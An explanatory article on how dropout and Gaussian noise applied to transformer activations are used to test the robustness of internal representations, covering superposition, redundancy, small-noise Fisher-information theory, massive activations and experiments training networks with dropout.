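# Dropout and Gaussian noise as tests of how robust a transformer's internal representations are

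## Activations, dropout and Gaussian noise: the basic terms

Dropout and Gaussian noise are two ways of randomly disturbing a neural network while it runs. Dropout sets some of the network's internal numbers to zero, and Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each of them. Both were first used to help train networks, but researchers also use them to test trained language models. They disturb the internal numbers, measure how much the output changes, and draw conclusions about how the model stores what it has computed. If the output hardly changes, the model may hold the same information in several places or spread it over many numbers, or it may not use the disturbed numbers.

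### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The first transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large models now use thousands. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights that sum to one over the tokens available to it, then uses them to take a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens. Several units called heads do this in parallel. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a "feed-forward network") works on each token separately. It maps the vector to a longer list of numbers, sets the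 negative ones to zero or close to it, and maps the result back to the original width. The entries of the longer list are called neurons.

Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so a running sum travels up through the layers for every token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one block adds stays available to later blocks unless something in between cancels it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write a layer in two lines, with h for the residual stream:

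ĥ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = ĥ + MLP(Norm(ĥ))

Norm is layer normalisation. The classic version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each entry by a learned factor. A newer version, RMSNorm, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square (rms), the square root of the average squared entry. Under either version, doubling h leaves Norm(h) as it was. A block therefore responds to the direction of the stream far more than to its length, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that a single entry can grow very large without much altering what the next block computes. (The 2017 transformer normalised after each addition instead of before each block. Most recent language models use the order shown here.)

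After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is any vector that the network computes for one token at one layer, such as the residual stream, a block's output, or the neuron values inside an MLP. Some papers use the word for a single entry of that vector.

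### Features, superposition and redundancy

Interpretability researchers often assume that an activation is a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French, and each feature corresponds to a direction. If the directions are w₁, w₂, … and the strengths of the features are x₁, x₂, …, the activation is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … In a well-known example from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue for this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but concede that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily.

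A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a small network had to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were often active, but when each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours, and the network has to tolerate this or filter it out.

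Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. If there are more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron. Still, the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to align with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. If you rotated it and adjusted the matrices that read from and write to it to match, the output would be exactly the same. Dropout acts on individual entries, so in the MLP it removes neurons that may be meaningful, while in the residual stream it acts along more or less arbitrary axes. Gaussian noise with the same σ in every entry has no preferred axes at either site.

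Distributed encoding and redundancy are easy to confuse. In a distributed encoding, one feature is spread over many neurons. Redundancy means that the same information is available from more than one part of the activation or network. Suppose two neurons encode two features of strengths f and g, the first with the value f + g and the second with f − g. Both features are spread over both neurons, but the encoding isn't redundant, because later blocks can't work out f or g from the first neuron alone. If three neurons each had the value f instead, later blocks could still recover f after losing any two of them.

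Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) make a similar distinction in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, the paper that introduced dropout. Using an analogy from genetics, they argue that a function that needs a large set of genes adapted to one another is less robust, despite involving many parts, than a function that an organism can achieve in several alternative ways, each with only a few such genes.

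### The two kinds of noise

Dropout at rate p acts on each entry of an activation separately, setting it to zero with probability p and otherwise dividing it by 1−p. At p = 0.1, it zeroes about a tenth of the entries and scales up the rest by about 11%. The rescaling keeps each entry's average value unchanged, since (1−p) · x/(1−p) = x. *Dropout* in the PyTorch software library follows this definition and returns its input unchanged when the model is not in training mode. Some older papers define p differently. In Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), it is the probability of *keeping* a unit.

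Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout to reduce overfitting. When a large network is trained on a small dataset, its units adapt to one another in ways that fail on new data. With dropout, no unit can depend on any other particular unit being present, so each has to learn something useful in many contexts. After training, Hinton and colleagues turned dropout off and ran the whole network. This is still the normal practice, though many recent language models omit dropout even in training. In Monte Carlo dropout, researchers instead leave dropout on in a trained model, run the same input many times and study the spread of the outputs.

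Gaussian noise of size σ adds to each entry an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Like dropout, it leaves each entry's average value unchanged. Dropout changes an entry in proportion to its value, so a zero stays zero, while additive Gaussian noise changes every entry by a similar amount. Many MLP neurons have values at or near zero for a given token, so dropout mainly disturbs the active neurons, and Gaussian noise also disturbs the inactive ones. Srivastava and colleagues tested a hybrid that multiplies each entry by a Gaussian random number with mean 1. Like dropout, this changes entries in proportion to their values, and as a training method it worked about as well as dropout or slightly better. Most of the tests on language models use additive noise instead.

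### Where the noise goes in

According to the review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), dropout during training usually acts on the token vectors at the input, the attention weights after the softmax, and each block's output just before it joins the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues used p = 0.1 on the block outputs and the input vectors. Dropout on attention weights works differently, because zeroing a weight stops one token from receiving information from another within one head but leaves the vectors that the other tokens supply intact. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) lists coarser training methods that drop entire heads or layers.

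Tests on trained models use some of the same sites and add a few. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, set the dropout rates for attention and feed-forward blocks separately, at 0.1 or 0.6, to see which kind of block tolerates more dropout. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturb the attention and MLP outputs in every layer, but only for the tokens of one chosen sentence. They also tried disturbing one third of the layers at a time, and tried a version of dropout with extra sites at the input vectors and inside the attention and MLP blocks. The extra sites made little difference to their results.

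Other experimenters add noise to the residual stream at a single layer. This set-up is probably the easiest to interpret, because they know the size of the disturbance, and any changes in later layers come from how the network processes it. With noise in every layer, each block receives an input that earlier noise has already altered, and then more noise is added to its output.

### How large is a given amount of noise?

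A dropout rate and a σ are not in the same units, but both convert to a distance and an angle. Take an activation x. Under dropout an entry xᵢ changes by −xᵢ with probability p and by xᵢ · p/(1−p) with probability 1−p. The average squared change is therefore

p·xᵢ² + (1−p) · (p/(1−p))² · xᵢ² = xᵢ² · p/(1−p).

Summed over all entries, the variance is p/(1−p) times the squared length of x, so dropout moves the vector by about √(p/(1−p)) times its length. Srivastava and colleagues give the same variance, but they use p for the probability of keeping a unit.

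The factor 1/(1−p) scales all the surviving entries equally, so it does not affect the vector's direction. The cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors is exactly the square root of the surviving entries' share of the old vector's squared length. On average that share is 1−p, so the cosine is about √(1−p).

Gaussian noise has an expected squared length of σ² times the number of entries, and x has a squared length of rms(x)² times the number of entries. The noise is therefore as long as the dropout disturbance when σ = rms(x) · √(p/(1−p)). In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to x, and adding a perpendicular vector of that length turns x by an angle whose cosine is √(1−p), the same as for dropout.

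| Dropout rate p | Distance moved, relative to the length of x (also the matching σ, relative to rms(x)) | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 18° |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 27° |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 45° |
| 0.6 | 1.22 | 51° |
| 0.9 | 3.00 | 72° |

Applying dropout to the whole residual stream is a large disturbance even at a rate of 0.1, because it moves the residual vector by a third of its length.

The dropout angles assume that no small group of entries dominates the vector, which can fail in the residual stream. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the stream's overall length varies little but is unevenly distributed over the entries, and a few "massive activations" can account for much of it. If one entry holds 80% of a vector's squared length, then at p = 0.1, nine runs in ten keep that entry and turn the vector by about 8°, while the tenth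 loses it and turns the vector by about 65°. Neither angle matches the 18° in the table. Gaussian noise does not have this problem, so dropout and Gaussian experiments with "matched" noise can still differ a good deal from run to run.

The effect of noise on a block's output also depends on how long that output is relative to the stream it joins. If the output is a tenth as long, dropout at 0.1 moves the stream by only a thirtieth of its length, or about 2°. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, block outputs shrink relative to the stream around the middle of the network and recover only in the last few layers, so the same dropout rate is a gentler test in most late layers than in early ones. The disturbances accumulate over many layers. If the block outputs and the input vector were all perpendicular to one another, dropout at 0.1 on each would move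 the final stream by a third of its length, before counting how later blocks react to the altered input.

A fixed σ is harder to compare across settings than a fixed p, because the noise's relative size depends on rms(x). The residual stream tends to get longer with depth, since each block adds to it, and Csordás and colleagues observed rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. If the stream becomes five times longer between an early and a late layer, a σ equal to the early layer's rms turns the early activation by 45° and the late one by 11°. A plot of sensitivity by layer at constant σ would then show late layers as more robust even if every layer reacted identically to a given angle.

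Architecture also affects how strong a given σ is. *LayerRoPE* (2026) proposes a way of scaling what each block takes in and adds. In one of its comparisons, between two 1.3-billion-parameter models with the same normalisation scheme, the one with the added scaling ended with 94 times the residual-stream variance of the other. Its residual-stream entries are typically almost ten times larger, so noise with the same σ is almost ten times weaker relative to them.

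The gap is even wider across released models. Fornasiere and colleagues measured the highest levels of Gaussian noise and dropout at which each model still answered at least 95% of simple comprehension questions correctly. The noise limit was σ = 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B and σ = 0.27, nearly 70 times as much, for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. The dropout limits were p = 0.52 and p = 0.86, which the formula above converts to 1.0 and 2.5 times the length of the disturbed vectors. By that measure, Seed tolerates somewhat more than twice as much disturbance. Most of the 70-fold difference in noise limits is probably due to Seed's larger block outputs and has little to do with robustness.

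### Measuring the response

The most common measure, KL divergence, compares next-token probabilities before and after the disturbance. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) is the disturbed one, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero only if the probabilities are unchanged, and it detects shifts too small to alter the model's choice of token. But it doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, so probability moving between two synonyms can produce the same value as probability moving from a right answer to a wrong one. When measured at a single position, it also misses any damage that appears only several tokens later.

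Accuracy on a set of questions has the opposite bias. Suppose a model gives 51% to the right answer and 49% to the only alternative. If noise swaps the two figures, the answer flips, but the KL divergence is below 0.001. If noise lowers the right answer's probability from 99% to 60%, the KL divergence is about 0.46, several hundred times larger, but accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy also can't register much further damage once it has fallen to chance.

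Some experiments measure how far an activation in a late layer has moved, rather than how the output has changed. This picks up effects that never reach the final probabilities, which helps in tracing a disturbance through the network but can overstate harm. The activation may have moved in a direction that the output matrix ignores, or changed only in length, which the final normalisation removes. Measurements inside the network can also understate harm. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the later layers' contributions to the stream changed little, yet the skipped layers mattered about as much for the output predictions as early ones did.

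All of these measures depend on the size of the noise. Testing one size gives only one point on a curve, which may be almost flat near zero noise (an "activation plateau") and steep at larger sizes.

Monte Carlo dropout also measures the spread of results over repeated runs. Caiado and Hahsler ran 19 models 100 times each on 200 true-or-false test items and used the standard deviation of the 100 accuracy scores as their main indicator of robustness. Their smallest models were perfectly stable by this measure. That result is hard to interpret without the models' accuracy, because a model that answered "true" to every item would also be perfectly stable. Caiado and Hahsler's own definition of robustness includes both stability and accuracy. A small spread also doesn't show that the individual answers are steady. If a model guessed at random with equal odds on every item in every run, it would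 average 50% accuracy, and its scores would have a standard deviation of only about 3.5 percentage points.

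## What theory says a small response to noise can mean

If the noise is weak enough, a network's response depends only on its derivatives at the undisturbed activation. The average response is then easy to calculate, and the calculation shows why a small response can have several explanations besides redundancy.

### Weak Gaussian noise

Let x be the activation and f(x) the output that the rest of the network computes from it, such as the logits. For a small disturbance δ,

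f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

J is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Its entry in row k and column i is the change in output k per unit change in entry i of x. Under Gaussian noise the entries of δ are independent and each has variance σ², so products of two different entries average to zero. Only the squares remain, and the expected squared change in the output is

E‖Jδ‖² = σ²‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of J (the squared Frobenius norm).

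KL divergence takes one more step. It is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so it has a minimum there, and the term proportional to δ vanishes. The leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = JᵀHJ.

The matrix H describes how the divergence responds to the logits. Its diagonal entries are P(t)(1 − P(t)), where P(t) is the probability of token t, and its off-diagonal entries are −P(t)P(u). F is the Fisher information matrix, "pulled back" through the Jacobian from the logits to the activation. Averaged over the noise, the divergence is

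E[KL] ≈ (σ²/2) · tr(F),

where tr(F) is the sum of F's diagonal entries.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived these expressions for the extra training loss that Gaussian noise causes. When several layers receive independent noise, their contributions add up, so a test that disturbs every layer at once measures only the total. For a training loss, the expressions leave out a term for the network's own curvature. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that this term is exactly zero for the KL divergence, so F is the exact second derivative of that divergence. In practice, ½ δᵀFδ closely matches the measured divergence. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared the two in 99 cases across 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured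 to predicted values had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

Because the formula is quadratic, noise that is ten times weaker has a hundredth of the effect. A plot of KL divergence against σ therefore starts flat for any smooth network. An activation plateau is evidence of something special only if it is flatter than a parabola.

The matrix H also makes the response depend on the model's confidence. If only two tokens are plausible and one has probability P, a given shift in the difference between their logits produces a divergence proportional to P(1 − P). This factor is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 when one token has 99%, about 25 times less. A model can therefore look robust on an easy prompt just because it is confident about the next token.

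### Dropout and the choice of axes

Under dropout, the change in entry i has variance xᵢ² · p/(1−p). With that in place of σ², the expected divergence becomes

E[KL] ≈ ½ · p/(1−p) · Σᵢ xᵢ²Fᵢᵢ.

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, derived the same weighting for the training loss, though they print the factor with the sign of its denominator reversed. They then trained language models with the formula as a penalty in place of dropout. On WikiText-103, a transformer reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 24.12 with the penalty, 23.39 with real dropout and 29.45 with neither, so the penalty reproduced most of dropout's benefit. Wei and colleagues warn that the expansion assumes small disturbances. Dropout at 0.1 moves a vector by a third of its length, so the formula is probably a better guide to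 what the response depends on than to its exact size.

Rotating the axes leaves tr(F) unchanged, but it changes the dropout sum. For example, if the activation is (1, 1) and later layers use only the difference between its two entries, dropping either entry changes the output. Rotating the axes by 45° and adjusting the later weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged, but the activation becomes (√2, 0) and later layers use only the second entry. Dropout can't change that entry because it is already zero, so dropout no longer affects the output. Gaussian noise has the same effect in both versions.

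Rescaling has the opposite effect. Multiplying a neuron's value by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten again leaves the function unchanged. The dropout response is also unchanged, because xᵢ² grows by a factor of 100 and Fᵢᵢ shrinks by the same factor. But the same Gaussian noise on that neuron has a hundredth of its former effect. The response to either kind of noise therefore depends on more than the model's behaviour. More generally, Picozzi points out that any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates can preserve the model's behaviour, as long as the later computation compensates.

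The architecture leaves the choice of axes in the residual stream arbitrary, but training can make some axes special. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) traces unusually large coordinates to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which keeps separate running averages of the gradient for each parameter. Computing those averages in a rotated basis nearly eliminated the large coordinates.

Large coordinates matter a lot for dropout because the formula squares them. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 residual-stream entries for a short text were enormous. The largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2, so its square is about 170 million times the median entry's. Setting these four entries to zero in an early layer reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, close to guessing.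 Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm. Fixing the four large entries at their average values also did no harm, which suggests that they work as constants and carry almost no information about the text.

Dropout on this residual stream at p = 0.1 would zero at least one of the four entries in about a third of runs (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). Losing one may do less damage than losing all four, but any collapse in those runs would mainly reflect a missing constant and would be little evidence of how the model stores features. These entries also distort comparisons with Gaussian noise. A single entry of 2,622 gives a vector of 4,096 entries an rms of at least 41, so the σ that matches dropout at 0.1 is about 14, or 70 times the median entry.

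Models differ in whether they have massive activations and in whether suppressing them does harm. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that massive activations in Llama and Qwen models occur at only a few tokens and only in the middle layers. Changing the normalisation suppressed them without making the model worse at predicting text. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which suppressing them harmed some models but not others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has no massive activations, but according to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), it still has coordinates that are large on most tokens. Dropout would disturb those coordinates more than the rest.

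### Three causes of a small response

Even when confidence and unusual coordinates play no part, a small response can have at least three causes. Later layers may not use the disturbed directions, the information may have copies elsewhere, or nonlinear processing may suppress the noise. Researchers can better distinguish these causes by also testing larger noise and deleting the disturbed part (for example, by replacing it with its average over many inputs).

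| Cause | Larger noise | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unused directions | Still no effect | No effect, even if every such direction goes |
| Copies | Error grows in proportion to the noise | Little effect until most or all of the copies go |
| Nonlinear suppression | Little effect up to a threshold, then a steep rise | Damage if the deleted part carried an active feature |

Real networks can combine all three, so these patterns are ideal cases.

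### Unused directions

Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions, later layers respond equally to 40 of them, and the rest have no effect. Gaussian noise spreads its energy (its squared length) evenly over all the dimensions, so only 40/4,096, or about 1%, falls in those 40. A perturbation of the same length confined to those 40 dimensions changes the output about 100 times as much, measured by squared change or KL divergence. The model looks robust to random noise even though it has no redundancy or error correction.

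Measurements of real models suggest that this example is realistic. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports the effective rank of the Jacobian from the first to the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Effective rank is a soft count of the directions that matter. It would be exactly 40 in the 40-direction example, and it was 6.7 out of 4,096 in Llama. Training seems to produce this concentration, since the same measure for another model, OLMo, fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it. For GPT-2, *Prompt Geometry* (2026) cites a measurement in which F had an effective dimension of a few percent of the activation space. Many weak directions could still matter together when the effective rank is low, because the measure gives most weight to the strongest ones.

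Random noise produces about the same average response whether there are 40 sensitive directions or 4,096 directions that are each about a hundredth as sensitive. Repeated runs can distinguish the two cases because the response varies more when there are fewer sensitive directions. With k equally sensitive directions, the squared output change has a relative standard deviation of √(2/k), which is 22% for k = 40 and 2% for k = 4,096.

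A more direct test is to choose the direction of the disturbance. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used F to find pushes that would change the form of a verb, say from "run" to "runs", with as little effect as possible on other predictions. In GPT-2 Small, the side effects were smaller than those of standard methods by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5, depending on the method. Pushes in different directions can therefore change the intended behaviour equally but have quite different side effects.

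Whether a direction is unused also depends on the input. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) defines a direction v as causally inert for a given input if Jv = 0, then averages sensitivity over many inputs to get a figure for the whole layer. Without that averaging, a direction that matters only in French text would look unused in a test on English.

The presence of information in a direction also does not prove that the model uses it. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that when only a few input features are active at once, a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights lets one read off whether both features in any given pair are present. Nobody trained the layer to compute these combinations, and later layers may not use them. If they don't, noise that destroyed the combinations would leave the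 output intact.

### Copies of the same information

Suppose m neurons all have the value v, and a later block averages them. Dropout acts on each neuron independently and gives each one a relative error with standard deviation √(p/(1−p)). Averaging m independent errors divides the standard deviation by √m, so the average has a relative error of

√(p / ((1−p)·m)).

At p = 0.1, this is 0.33 for one copy, 0.17 for four and 0.07 for 25.

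Averaging helps only to the extent that the errors are independent. If noise enters the residual stream at one layer and 25 attention heads then compute the same feature from the disturbed vector, all 25 results contain the same error, and averaging them does not reduce it. If the noise is partly shared, so that each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the relative error of the average of m copies is √(p/(1−p)) · √(ρ + (1−ρ)/m). With ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.1, 25 copies reduce the error only to 0.12, and no number of copies can reduce it below 0.105. A model with many redundant copies of a feature may therefore tolerate noise inside one copy but fail when noise enters before the copies are computed.

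Even independent Gaussian noise is a poor test of whether a value is stored in several copies. Averaging m copies of v under noise of size σ leaves an error of σ/√m, or σ/(v√m) relative to v. A single neuron with the value v√m has the same relative error, so the copies resist Gaussian noise only because together they form a longer vector. Dropout distinguishes the two cases, since at p = 0.1 the single large neuron still has a relative error of 0.33.

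Dropout can also make a distributed encoding look redundant when it isn't. In the earlier example, two neurons have values f + g and f − g, and a later block can compute f as half their sum. If g is zero, both neurons equal f, and dropout at 0.1 leaves a relative error of 0.24, the same as for two copies. If g is three times as large as f, the error in f rises to 0.75, because losing a neuron also leaves part of g uncancelled. Dropout tests on inputs with few active features could therefore overstate redundancy. Deletion is a clearer test, because with real copies any one neuron is enough to recover f, whatever the value of g.

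### Nonlinear suppression and error correction

A nonlinear function can remove small disturbances altogether. Hänni and colleagues use one built from ReLUs, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise:

round(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3).

Suppose a function outputs 0 for inputs below 1/3 and 1 for inputs above 2/3, and rises linearly in between. If a feature is either absent (0) or present (1), the function removes any error smaller than 1/3. Its derivative is zero at 0 and 1, so the small-noise formula predicts no response, just as it does for an unused direction. But moving the input from 0 to 1 also moves the output from 0 to 1, so a test has to include large disturbances as well as small ones.

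Hänni and colleagues give a reason to expect error correction of this kind in networks that compute with features in superposition. Suppose the directions of two features, A and B, have a cosine of 0.1. When A is present and B is absent, the activation's dot product with B's direction is 0.1, although the correct value is 0. If five such features are present and their overlaps with B all have the same sign, the result is 0.5, halfway between absent and present. A network that only stores features can tolerate some of this interference. Computing with them is harder because each layer builds new features from inaccurate values and adds interference of its own. If every layer doubled the error it received, an initial error of 0.05 would reach 0.8 after four layers, enough to make an absent feature look almost present.

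Hänni and colleagues note that simply stacking such layers can make the error grow exponentially with depth, so they alternate computing layers with correction layers. A correction layer estimates each feature, adds or subtracts the result at a random set of neurons, and rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. With 4,096 neurons and 16 active features, each feature would use around 16 neurons, so the design combines distributed encoding with nonlinear suppression. The output is again in superposition, so some interference returns, but less than before.

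A correction layer can handle only a limited number of features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) restates this limit by comparing the error the layer tolerates with the error interference produces. If we ignore logarithmic factors and hold the number of active features fixed, a layer with m features in d dimensions tolerates errors up to about d^(1/4)/m^(1/2), while interference produces errors of about d^(−1/2). The two are equal at m = d^(3/2), or about 262,000 features for d = 4,096. The tolerance shrinks as m grows, so in this model a network that packs in more features can withstand less noise, and strong robustness would be a poor sign of heavy superposition.

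The theory also predicts that an error-correcting network should suppress random pushes but respond to pushes along feature directions. A random push of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions changes the dot product with any given feature direction by only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Even the largest change among 262,000 features would typically be about 0.07, far below the threshold of 1/3. A push of the same length along B's own direction changes B's value by 1, so the network can't distinguish it from B being present.

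Weak noise can't fully test this prediction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, note that a quadratic response such as ½ δᵀFδ has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the space has dimensions, while superposition involves many more features. The problem appears even with two perpendicular features, A and B. If a push of length 1 produces a response of 4 along A and 1 along B, a push of the same length along an equal mixture of the two produces 2.5. The network therefore responds more strongly to the mixture, which is not a feature, than to B. To avoid this limitation, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use larger disturbances and fit an exponent to the response, where 2 is the quadratic case.

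It is unclear how far the argument applies to real language models, and Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their picture "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". They assume features that are either on or off, with few active at once, and their networks have MLP layers but no attention. Their results describe how the required width grows for very large networks but don't give exact figures for a particular model. A network could also avoid long chains of computation in superposition, in which case it would need little correction.

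Nonlinear suppression can have other origins. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that training may have made the network generally insensitive to small changes, or that later layers may pull unusual activations back towards the region where real ones lie, without treating individual features separately. Normalisation is a simpler case. At a token with a massive activation, it divides the whole vector by a very large number, so noise the size of an ordinary entry nearly vanishes before the next block receives it. This doesn't correct any error, because the ordinary entries shrink by the same factor and the noise stays just as large relative to them.

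## Experiments that train networks with and without dropout

Hinton and colleagues designed dropout to stop units from depending on one another, so we might expect a network trained with it to store the same information in several places. Researchers can check this by training the same network with and without dropout, and have done so with image networks, very small networks on an artificial task, and language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Dropout changed what the networks learned in each case, but the evidence that it creates redundant copies is mostly indirect.

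### Why dropout should favour redundancy

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, give an argument from information theory. Suppose each layer of a network can carry an amount of information C, and dropout erases a fraction D of its neurons. A network that uses its whole capacity has nothing in reserve. It loses a fraction D of its information at the first dropout layer, a fraction D of the remainder at the next, and so on. After N dropout layers it has

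C(1 − D)^N

left. A network with a redundant code sends less information to begin with and uses the spare capacity for error correction. Each layer can then restore what dropout erased before the next erasure, so the losses don't accumulate, and the network can carry about

C(1 − D)

through any number of layers. With D = 0.1 and 12 dropout layers, the network without redundancy keeps 28% of C, and the one with error correction keeps 90%.

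A network can add redundancy by mixing features as well as by copying them. Suppose six neurons carry three features, a, b and c. With two copies of each (a, a, b, b, c, c), the network can lose any one neuron, but it loses a feature if both copies go. If the neurons instead have the values a, b, c, a + b, b + c and a + c, all three features can be recovered after losing any two neurons. At D = 0.1, dropout would destroy at least one feature in about 3% of runs with the copies and about 0.35% with the mixtures. Three of the six neurons in the mixed version are polysemantic, which illustrates why Marshall and Kirchner expect dropout to discourage neurons with a single meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists this effect of dropout among the possible explanations of polysemantic neurons.

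The mixtures are harder to use, though. To recover a from c and a + c, a later layer has to detect that the neuron for a is missing, and a fixed weighted sum can't do that. Marshall and Kirchner's proof avoids this problem because a neuron in it is zero only when it has been erased. In a real MLP, many neurons are at or near zero without having been erased, so real networks probably fall short of C(1 − D).

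Transformers also need less error correction than the argument implies. A feature that one block writes to the residual stream usually passes through dropout only once, as it enters the stream, however many layers follow. The argument is based on the premise that all the information passes through dropout at every layer.

Marshall and Kirchner tested whether a network can learn error correction by training a very deep one to preserve information about its input through many dropout layers. Their estimate of the surviving information did not decay exponentially. Because they chose a task that needs error correction, the result shows that training can find an error-correcting code, but not that it does so on ordinary tasks.

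### What dropout changed in image networks

Marshall and Kirchner looked for redundancy in a network with a more ordinary task. They recorded a layer's activations for many inputs and computed their covariance matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. The matrix's eigenvalues are the variances of the activations along perpendicular directions. When sorted from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues often roughly follow a power law, with the k-th eigenvalue proportional to k^α for some negative α. At α = −1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and at α = −2 it has a hundredth.

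In a highly redundant code, many neurons' activations rise and fall together, so a few directions hold most of the variance and the eigenvalues decrease steeply. A code with no redundancy uses all directions about equally, so the eigenvalues decrease slowly. Marshall and Kirchner therefore treat a more negative α as a sign of more redundancy.

They applied this to an autoencoder, an image network that compresses a picture into 256 numbers and then reconstructs it, and trained versions with dropout rates from 0 to 80%. Higher rates generally made α more negative. Without dropout, α rose above −1 in the middle layers, but at a rate of 20% it stayed close to −1. At high rates, the spectra of the middle and late layers also became more step-like, with a group of strong directions followed by a sharp drop, which Marshall and Kirchner interpret as a signature of error correction. (The paper is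 inconsistent about some details. One passage describes an autoencoder trained on the ImageNet pictures without dropout, while the methods section describes training on the smaller CIFAR-10 set with a rate of 0.2.)

However, a steep spectrum is weak evidence of copied features. A layer of 100 neurons that all have the value f contains 100 copies of f, and a layer in which one neuron has the value f and the other 99 are constant contains only one, but each covariance matrix has exactly one nonzero eigenvalue. Dropout could steepen the spectrum by making the network copy its features or by making it learn fewer of them. The eigenvalues also can't show whether a feature is spread over many neurons, because rotating the activations doesn't change the eigenvalues.

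Marshall and Kirchner varied dropout only in image networks. The only language model they measured was OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, as released. Its α stayed above −1 at every depth, which by their criterion means relatively little redundancy, even though OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout at 0.1. Without a GPT-2 XL trained without dropout for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether dropout changed α.

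They also asked GPT-4 to explain what makes single neurons and random combinations of neurons active, and scored each explanation by how well another model could use it to predict the activity. Explanations of random combinations scored well in the layers where explanations of single neurons scored badly. This is some evidence that meaningful directions in those layers don't correspond to single neurons, but it doesn't show whether dropout is the reason.

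In *Understanding Transformer Encoder-Decoder Representations through Bernoulli Dropout*, Chen (2026) trained versions of a small French-to-English transformer that zero some of the numbers passed from the encoder to the decoder, varying the dropout setting, and concluded that these numbers are highly redundant. The results don't support this well. At a setting of 0.5, accuracy fell from 83% to 67%, and BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, fell from 84 to 28. Another problem is that the mask, as the paper defines it, zeroes every entry smaller than the setting, whereas ordinary dropout chooses entries at random. A network could adapt to this mask by storing important information in large entries, without any redundancy.

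### Fewer features, more polysemantic neurons

If redundancy uses up capacity, a network of fixed size should have room for fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, using multi-task sparse parity. Each input has 12 bits, in three groups of four, plus a signal that selects one group. The network has to report whether the selected group has an odd or even number of ones. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons and applied dropout to that layer at rates from 0 to 0.9.

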